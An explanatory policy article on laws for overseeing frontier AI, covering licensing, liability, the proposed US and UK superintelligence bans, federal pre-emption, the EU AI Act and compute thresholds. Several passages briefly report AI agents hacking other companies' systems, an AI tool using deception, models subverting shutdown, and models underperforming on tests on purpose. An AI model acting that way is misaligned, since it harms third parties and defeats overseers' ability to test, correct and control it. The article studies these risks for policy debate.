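# Government Oversight of Advanced AI Development: Bans, Licences, Penalties and Public Ownership of AGI

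## What would it mean to ban advanced AI development without state oversight?

Government oversight of advanced AI development is the use of law to decide who may build the most capable AI systems, and on what terms. In the United States and the European Union, anyone may currently train a model of any size without permission, and officials often see the model only when its developer is about to sell it. Bills now before several legislatures would change this. Some would ban building superintelligent systems altogether, and others would require a permit to build the most advanced systems. Further proposals would put such systems under public ownership.

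Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the models behind them, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Engineers don't choose the weights themselves but set up a training run, in which thousands of chips process huge quantities of text and other data for weeks or months and repeatedly adjust the weights to produce better outputs. A run's size is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model, so a rule that binds only the company that made the model does not cover other people who run a stolen or published copy.

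Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses people in most fields, and each bill defines it differently. The term can now mislead in the United States, because on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. An ordinary spam filter therefore probably counts as super intelligence in a federal report. Bills to ban superintelligence use the word in its older, much narrower sense.

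Read literally, "a ban on AI development without state oversight" describes a licensing system, in which development is illegal without a permit. Most countries treat flying an airliner or running a nuclear reactor this way. Under a prohibition, no permit would be available.

### Eight legal tools and one company

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, is about to train a large model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Lawmakers could respond in roughly eight ways.

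The weakest arrangement is a voluntary commitment. Larkfield announces that it will check, before release, whether the model helps people to build weapons or break into computers. If it skips the check, it has broken a promise and perhaps misled its investors, but it has not broken any law about AI. Under a disclosure duty, Larkfield must publish a safety plan and report serious accidents. The plan may still be a bad one, because the law punishes only failing to disclose or lying. An audit requirement adds an outsider who checks whether Larkfield follows its plan. An unfavourable audit can embarrass the company or give a prosecutor evidence, but it does not stop the training run. Under mandatory testing before release, Larkfield must give the finished model to evaluators and wait for the results. The statute determines whether a bad result blocks the release or is only made public.

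All four leave Larkfield free to start training, even though some of the feared harms can happen without a release. A thief can steal the weights from the company's servers, and a model can do damage during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times).

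Under a licensing system, Larkfield may not begin its run until a regulator has approved it. The approval would probably rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator can attach conditions and later withdraw the licence. Under a pause, Larkfield and everyone else in its position must stop until a set date or until someone meets a stated condition, and they cannot apply for permission to continue sooner. Under a prohibition, they must stop permanently unless the legislature changes the law.

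State monopoly is at the far end, next to prohibition, even though it still allows the model to be trained. Larkfield loses the right to train it, but a public body may do so, possibly with Larkfield's former staff. The order of the eight tools therefore reflects how much freedom a private company keeps, not how safe the result is. A well-run licensing office could easily make the world safer than a reckless public laboratory.

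### Control in advance or liability afterwards

Licences, pauses and prohibitions apply before anything has gone wrong. The main alternative is liability, under which a company may do as it likes but must pay for any damage it causes. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between the two approaches. Two favour liability, because companies usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and because a liability rule costs the state little until an accident happens. The other two favour regulation, because a wrongdoer may be unable to pay for the whole harm or may never be sued.

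Supporters of advance control think frontier AI is an extreme case of a company's inability to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose Larkfield is worth $50 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a court can take at most Larkfield's $50 billion, so the company's expected liability is only $50 million. In general, if p is the probability of the accident, H the harm and A the company's assets, the public faces an expected loss of p × H while the company faces only p × min(H, A). A safeguard that costs $1 billion and removes the risk would spare the public $10 billion in expected harm, but Larkfield's shareholders would lose money by paying for it because it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $50 million.

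They also argue that damages cannot remedy irreversible harm, because they require a plaintiff, a working court and a loss that money can repair. If people permanently lose control of a powerful system, or a new pathogen kills vast numbers of people, a judgment several years later would not deter anyone or undo the harm.

Defenders of liability reply that a legislature can require insurance, which raises the sum available, though no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a company pays for the uninsurable risk while it still exists to pay. This works only if such accidents happen before a catastrophe does. The disagreement depends on the worst harm one considers realistic. The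 largest developers can pay for a cyberattack costing a few billion dollars, so liability can deal with much of that risk, but it is not enough by itself to deal with the loss of control that supporters of a ban fear.

American lawmakers are also pursuing liability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has circulated a discussion draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable for harm their systems cause through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

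### The licensing proposals of 2023

The AI industry itself brought the idea of licensing frontier AI to Congress. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above some level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework in which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Critics suspected from the start that established companies liked licences because licensing would keep newcomers out.

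The fullest argument from 2023 is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would struggle: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, misuse is hard to stop once a model is in use, and capabilities spread through theft, publication or imitation. They concluded that governments should act at several points in a model's life, including training. They asked for safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what companies are doing, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. They were fairly tentative about licensing, more so than later campaigners who cite the paper.

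Licensing did not become law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

### The law in December 2026

The US federal government now relies on voluntary commitments from AI developers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities.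 Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The same section disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A source told Axios that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for language of this kind (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The source added that David Sacks, an influential adviser who had by then left the White House, won the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. The clause governs only how officials read that section of the order, and it doesn't limit what Congress may enact or a later president may sign.

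On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for all of this. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, attended but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported. The accord sets no common auditor or standard testing method, Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*, so Larkfield could satisfy it with an evaluator and a test of its own choosing. Arnold & Porter still see some legal risk for a company that signs the accord and then doesn't follow it. Regulators or private parties could sue over deceptive practices, and securities regulators could act if the company misled its shareholders.

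Binding duties on AI developers in the United States come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature followed with SB 315, which differs from both in requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Of the eight tools, these measures use disclosure and audit, and none of the three requires Larkfield to get permission before it trains a model.

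Even these light duties have met strong federal resistance. When Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a bill on safety plans and incident reports, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". The bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### Who may regulate: the fight over pre-emption

Under the US constitutional doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire field. This affects every proposal to oversee AI development, because a federal statute could set a demanding national rule or could override state rules and put little in their place.

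The early attempts were of the latter kind. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill (Kohler, 2025, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed this defeat on the lack of any serious federal standard to replace the state laws. Trump then issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

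In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a more serious bargain in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have required frontier developers to disclose information about their models, undergo a form of third-party audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, it would have suspended for three years much of the states' power to regulate model development. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter of protest.

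On 23 July the two sponsors replaced that draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the House referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" seems to leave existing laws in place. The bill would also allow something close to a pause on a single model. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or deployment, as Policy Gradients explained. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

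The midterm elections of 3 November changed the negotiations. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a new outline under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. He hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027 (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

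Industry groups argue for a single rule because following fifty sets of definitions and duties is expensive, especially for small firms. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, repeated this argument at a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is reasonable for AI law in general but much weaker for frontier development, where a threshold of 10^26 operations excludes nearly every small firm and the state laws are similar. Fiefia, on the same panel, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to excluding the states for three years while the technology is changing so fast. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

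Neither side can easily get its way. The law firm Jones Walker notes in *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) that the Democrats lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and that the election left the executive orders standing. The National Law Review expects state laws to keep setting the baseline. It also reports that Democrats disagree about licensing, and that one of their proposals is a federal charter for AI firms, modelled on banking. Licensing is therefore under discussion again but far from being enacted.

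### The European Union's powers

The EU has gone further than Washington. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

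For Larkfield this is the strongest law on either side of the Atlantic, because the European Commission could take its product off a market of about 450 million people. But the law doesn't require a licence, so Larkfield would only have to notify the Commission once it knew that its run would cross the threshold, and could then train the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission's strongest remedy applies to sales within the EU, so it would do little to stop a company that trained a dangerous model in another country and kept it for its own use.

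## What exactly would the bills to ban superintelligence forbid?

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would make some AI development a crime, going beyond the duties that the European Union and California impose on developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the US Congress, would impose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced systems. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in the UK Parliament, has no pause, but would punish people for improving certain skills in an AI system or for letting AI systems run AI research with too little human direction. Because the bills define superintelligence differently, a system could be illegal in Britain and legal in America, or the reverse.

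### Sponsors and status

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the American bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both versions are in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that some employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that shares many of the sponsors' worries, praised them for acting but called for a "more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

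Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress sits in January, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. They want the Democrats, who will then control both chambers, to make it a top priority. But President Trump has dismissed calls for a pause, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and the Democrats cannot override a veto on their own.

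Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, and they go to committee only if MPs approve them at a second reading. The government will not back this one, though it is considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo's (2026) *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

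ControlAI published the bill the day before Sobel introduced it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The section numbers below come from an earlier draft from May. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted in September matches that draft's almost word for word, but other clauses may have changed.

### What the American bill would ban permanently

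Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the permanent ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system counts if it outperforms people at thinking in most fields or tasks, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to wipe out or disempower humanity. The ban would therefore cover a harmless system that outperforms people in most fields, as well as a system with quite narrow abilities that could overthrow a government.

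The first definition is unclear about which humans it refers to. Today's leading chatbots already translate, program and summarise better than the average adult, so a prosecutor could argue that they exceed average human performance in a great many tasks. The bar is much higher if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field. A court would have to choose between these two standards to apply the ban.

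There is also a set of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and published accounts disagree about what would happen to a system that has them. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar described a ban on systems with these characteristics, which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban itself covers systems that can subvert shutdown commands, but the future regulator would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

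AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have disclosed cases of unprompted behaviour by AI models, including one in which an AI tool used deception to reach its goal. A flat ban on systems that can deceive people would therefore apply to products already on sale, while a rule that treats deception as a warning sign would only bring them closer supervision.

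### From "match" to "exceed"

The sponsors narrowed the first definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, proposed to ban AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", along with any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In the press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition requires a system to exceed human performance, not just match it, across "most domains". The sponsors may not have settled on the broader wording even at the start, because the press release from Sanders's office on 3 September referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

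The difference is easiest to see with four hypothetical systems.

| System | Summary of 3 September | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Equals skilled professionals in nearly every field but surpasses them in none | Banned | Not banned |
| Surpasses the best people in mathematics, programming and biology but is worse than people in most fields | Banned if three fields are "a broad range" | Not banned |
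| Surpasses people in most fields | Banned | Banned |
| Weak in most fields but able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Banned | Banned |

The first row is artificial general intelligence in the usual sense, and the new wording removes it from the ban. Some companies use the same name for a higher goal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is closer to the third row, so a company that reached that goal might still break the law.

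Nearly all the systems removed from the ban would still be large enough to fall under the bill's pause, and after the pause a company would need the state's permission to build them. The change therefore moves AGI from prohibition to licensing. It may matter less than it seems to, because a system as capable as a skilled professional could surely deceive people. If the precursor characteristics are grounds for a ban, that ability would bring most of these systems back under it.

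People who fear a loss of control have good reason to prefer the earlier wording. A system that only equals a human expert can run as thousands of copies, work without rest and perhaps help to build its successor, so the step from "match" to "exceed" might be short. But "match" combined with "a broad range" arguably describes chatbots that millions of people already use. The sponsors want the regulator to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the September 3 wording, read literally, might have required that for ChatGPT. The introduced version is easier to defend for that reason.

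Sanders and Casar also left the phrase about easy modification out of their later press release. If the bill omits it too, a company could train a system with superhuman abilities, suppress them in a final round of training, and argue that the system no longer exceeds human performance. Anyone who obtained the weights might be able to restore those abilities cheaply.

### A pause with a condition instead of a date

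The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained using 10^25 operations or more. Stan explains that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired all its staff and written its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to develop or sell such systems. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and people could probably keep using existing chatbots.

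The length of the pause would depend heavily on politics. The president nominates a cabinet secretary, the Senate confirms the nominee and Congress funds the staff. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, without voting to extend it. An administration that favoured the industry could shorten it by declaring a small staff complete and adopting minimal rules. Even ordinary disputes can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. Setting a date for the pause to end unless Congress renews it would reduce this problem, but would also give the industry a reason to obstruct the department until then.

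A second difficulty is that a pause could block repairs to existing models. Suppose a company discovers during the pause that its model will help people make a nerve agent if they phrase the request in a certain way. The usual repair is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further so that it refuses. This adjusts the model's weights, just as training it to be better at chemistry would. If the pause forbids companies to modify covered models and has no exception for repairs, it would forbid this repair too.

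The company could still filter out dangerous requests, restrict who may use the model, or switch it off, all without changing the weights. But filters miss some requests, and switching off a model used by hospitals and businesses is a drastic response to one flaw. The bill would let the department order a company to modify a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide. That power may not help during the pause, when the department would still be hiring.

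Sanders and Casar mention no exception for safety work in the summaries they published in September. Writing one would be hard because training that makes a model follow safety instructions more reliably tends to make it follow other instructions more reliably too. A workable exception would probably let a company make a safety fix immediately, but require it to notify the government and have the modified model tested afterwards for new dangerous abilities.

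### The British definition: a threat to the state

Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The bill contains no comparison with human intelligence.

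A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician would be legal under this definition if it posed no such threat. A much narrower program might be illegal if it could adapt to its surroundings and shut down military and police networks, even though few people would call it intelligent. Section 3 also doesn't require the system to act by itself, so a tool that is dangerous only in the hands of a hostile government might count. The definition is broader than what Sobel warned Parliament about. According to Pinsent Masons, he spoke of "an entity in its own right" that could improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down.

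The ban binds the Crown, so the army and intelligence services could not build superintelligence either. This rules out a state monopoly. It also creates a problem for the Ministry of Defence, because an AI weapon that could paralyse an enemy's armed forces could presumably paralyse Britain's.

### Four precursor skills

Since section 3 describes a finished system, most of the draft's practical effect comes from rules that apply earlier. The home secretary must issue regulations that list four precursor skills, whose growth the drafters treat as a sign that superintelligence is near:

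- **Cyberattack:** gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks.
- **Human manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into acts that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or to endanger public safety or national security. Expression protected by the European Convention on Human Rights does not count as such an act.
- **Acquiring money:** obtaining or controlling enough money, credit or revenue to buy infrastructure, services or staff.
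- **High-risk technology:** designing, making, modifying or procuring chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or other weapons, vehicles and robots that can physically harm people.

A system has one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", with no meaningful human direction of the important steps. For example, a system qualifies if it finds the flaw, writes the attack and gets in while its owner only supplies a computer, but a chatbot that writes one piece of code for a hacker does not. The home secretary can add skills with Parliament's approval.

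Developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvements in these skills. An improvement would be material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase. The precautions would have to include filtering the training data and making sure that training does not reward the skills. A developer who failed to take them without a reasonable excuse would commit an offence, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

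All this depends on the home secretary's regulations. The draft sets no deadline for issuing them, although it sets six-month deadlines for several other tasks. A reluctant minister could therefore delay much of the British ban by doing nothing. In America, inaction by a reluctant administration would prolong the pause.

### Intention and recklessness

Section 7 makes it a crime to develop superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, with either of two states of mind. The first is met when a person intentionally engages in activities designed to develop or facilitate superintelligence. It is no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed an industry code or was a sideline to other research.

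The word "facilitate" greatly broadens this offence, because it includes activities designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. For example, a security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The company has no interest in superintelligence, but it is deliberately improving a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its good purpose would not protect it, so the company would have to rely on prosecutors choosing not to charge it.

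The second state of mind is reckless disregard. Under section 8, this requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop or facilitate superintelligence. The person must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

Two presumptions help the prosecution. Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a general-purpose model in Manchester. Its previous model could break into 15% of a set of practice networks without help, and the new one breaks into 40%. An expert would surely call that a meaningful increase, so the court would presume a substantial risk. If Larkfield also skipped the required filtering of its training data, and the omission was connected with the risk, the court would presume recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.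 If Larkfield took every required precaution, prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped. The court would consider whether Larkfield had ignored warnings or test results.

The first presumption would apply to almost any successful frontier developer, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. A company's legal protection would therefore depend on the required precautions and on what the court thinks a reasonable developer would do. The draft gives credit only for precautions that prevent a superintelligence from coming into existence, so those that only manage its dangers, such as locking it in a secure building, would not help a company's case.

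Employees may also be liable if they share responsibility for the company's offence or take part in the activities behind it. An employee can avoid liability by showing that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This is a hard test for a junior engineer who sees only a small part of a project. The American bill also covers recklessness, but Tom's Guide reports that its criminal penalties apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to individuals unaffiliated with a company, which suggests ordinary employees are at less risk.

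### If Claude's research took place in London

Section 14 of the British draft makes it a separate offence to engage intentionally in automated AI research, and the offence requires no link to superintelligence. Section 6 defines such research as the objective of enabling AI systems that act with "material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". A system has material autonomy if it meets two conditions. It must determine or materially influence the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research. And no human being has specified or approved these in advance of each material stage. (The draft contains a numbering mistake here, but the meaning is clear enough.)

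Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research under human supervision. Suppose Anthropic did this work in London.

The first condition, "materially influences", is easy to meet. A system that leads a project almost certainly influences its methods. The condition would probably also cover much human-led research, whenever people adopt an experimental design that Claude suggested.

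The second condition depends on what supervision involves from day to day. A researcher might ask Claude to find a better way of selecting training data. On Monday Claude proposes five experiments and the researcher approves them. On Tuesday night the first results are disappointing, so Claude drops three of the experiments, designs a new one and runs it. The researcher reads the results on Wednesday morning. She has supervised the work throughout and could have stopped it at any time. But she did not approve the new design in advance, and if it was a material stage, Claude acted with material autonomy. Claude would not have done so if it had waited until Wednesday for her approval.

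To be banned, the research must also be done by AI "to a substantial extent". The draft doesn't define this phrase, but a quarter of a leading laboratory's research would be hard to call insubstantial. Anthropic would also be acting intentionally, since it chose to give Claude the work. Much of the benefit of letting an AI system lead research is that nobody has to approve each change of plan, so at least part of the 26% would probably be illegal in London. Research meant to make AI safer would not be exempt. Keeping the computers abroad might not avoid the ban, because the law would apply if a substantial part of the organisational steps took place in the United Kingdom.

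Anthropic could try to comply by adding approvals. The draft's definition of the precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the draft has no such rule for approving research. A researcher who clicked "approve" on forty plans in ten minutes, without reading them, might therefore satisfy section 6 as written. A court could decide that this is not real approval, but a better draft would settle the point by applying the same standard in both places.

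The American bill addresses the same worry by targeting "recursive self-improvement", according to Casar. Common Dreams explains this as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Research that people supervise would seem to fall outside that description. But Casar also said the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. If the law applies to the capacity, a company could break it by owning a model that can do the research, even if it never uses the model that way.

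### Testing for a system that does not exist

Critics of both bills can object that no test can establish that a system is superintelligent before it exists. Testing against the American definition would require an agreed list of domains and a human score in each, and no such list exists. Testing against the British definition would require finding out whether a system could defeat the police or the army, which nobody can test safely. A ban on development is even harder to enforce, because prosecutors may have to prove what an unfinished system would have become. Tests can also miss a model's abilities, either because the testers did not find the right way to bring them out or because the model performs badly on purpose.

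ControlAI argues that the law can rely on skills that testers can measure now. Regulations could set test methods and thresholds, and the results would be evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. A prosecutor could then bring a case over a precursor skill without showing that anyone had built a superintelligence.

Such testing works best for cyberattacks. Testers can give each model the same set of practice networks and count how many it breaks into without help. They can also test whether a model earns money in a simulated market, although success there may not carry over to a real one. Weapons and manipulation are harder to test, since no ethical tester would let a model make a real pathogen or talk volunteers into seriously hurting themselves. Testers have to use milder substitutes, such as having the model answer virology exam questions or persuade people to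 give up a small payment, and it is uncertain how well these predict the dangerous skills.

The draft treats greater skill as a sign of "proximity" to superintelligence, but nobody knows how the two are related, so even a perfect measurement of skill would not show how close a model is. A model that breaks into twice as many networks is a better hacker, but it may be no closer to overpowering a state. ControlAI's approach makes the ban much easier to enforce, but it also forbids many things that are not superintelligence. This seems acceptable for skills that are dangerous in their own right, as independent hacking and weapon-making plainly are. It is harder to justify for earning money, which many companies want their AI systems to do.

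Another problem is that testers can measure a skill only after a model has had some training. They can test the model at intervals during the run and stop the run if the scores rise too far. But a government that wants to decide whether a run may begin needs something it can know beforehand, such as how much computation the developer plans to use.

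## Can a limit on training compute pick out the right systems?

Before training starts, a developer can estimate the training compute from the planned size of the model and the amount of data it will learn from. Nobody can estimate the finished model's capabilities in the same way, and developers often discover them only after training, or even after release. This is why governments use compute as a proxy for capability, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, has found that models trained with more compute tend to score better on standard tests, which makes compute a reasonable proxy. A compute threshold also spares most of the industry, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

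### Estimating compute in advance

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's weights) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

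A regulator can check Larkfield's figure against its hardware. Chips like those Meta used for Llama each perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16,000 of them would finish the run in about 65 days. If Larkfield has reserved twice as many chips for six months, it is probably planning a larger run.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the result is about 3.3 × 10^24, well below either threshold.

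Outsiders without the developer's figures estimate compute much less accurately. Epoch AI sometimes has to infer compute from test scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the lower threshold. Officials therefore need the developer's own records.

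### Where the thresholds are

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10538, the Sanders–Casar bill | At least 10^25 | The secretary of the new AI department, every year |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 | The energy secretary proposes a new definition and Congress must approve it |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26; most duties also depend on revenue and spending | An under secretary of commerce, who can only raise it |
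| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |

The Standard reported the compute figure that determines which systems the pause in H.R. 10538 would stop. US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before they release a covered system.

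The tenfold difference between the thresholds greatly changes how many models they cover. In a count up to mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 published models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of its estimates exceeded 10^26, those for xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI called the second speculative.

Both numbers have almost certainly risen since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028.

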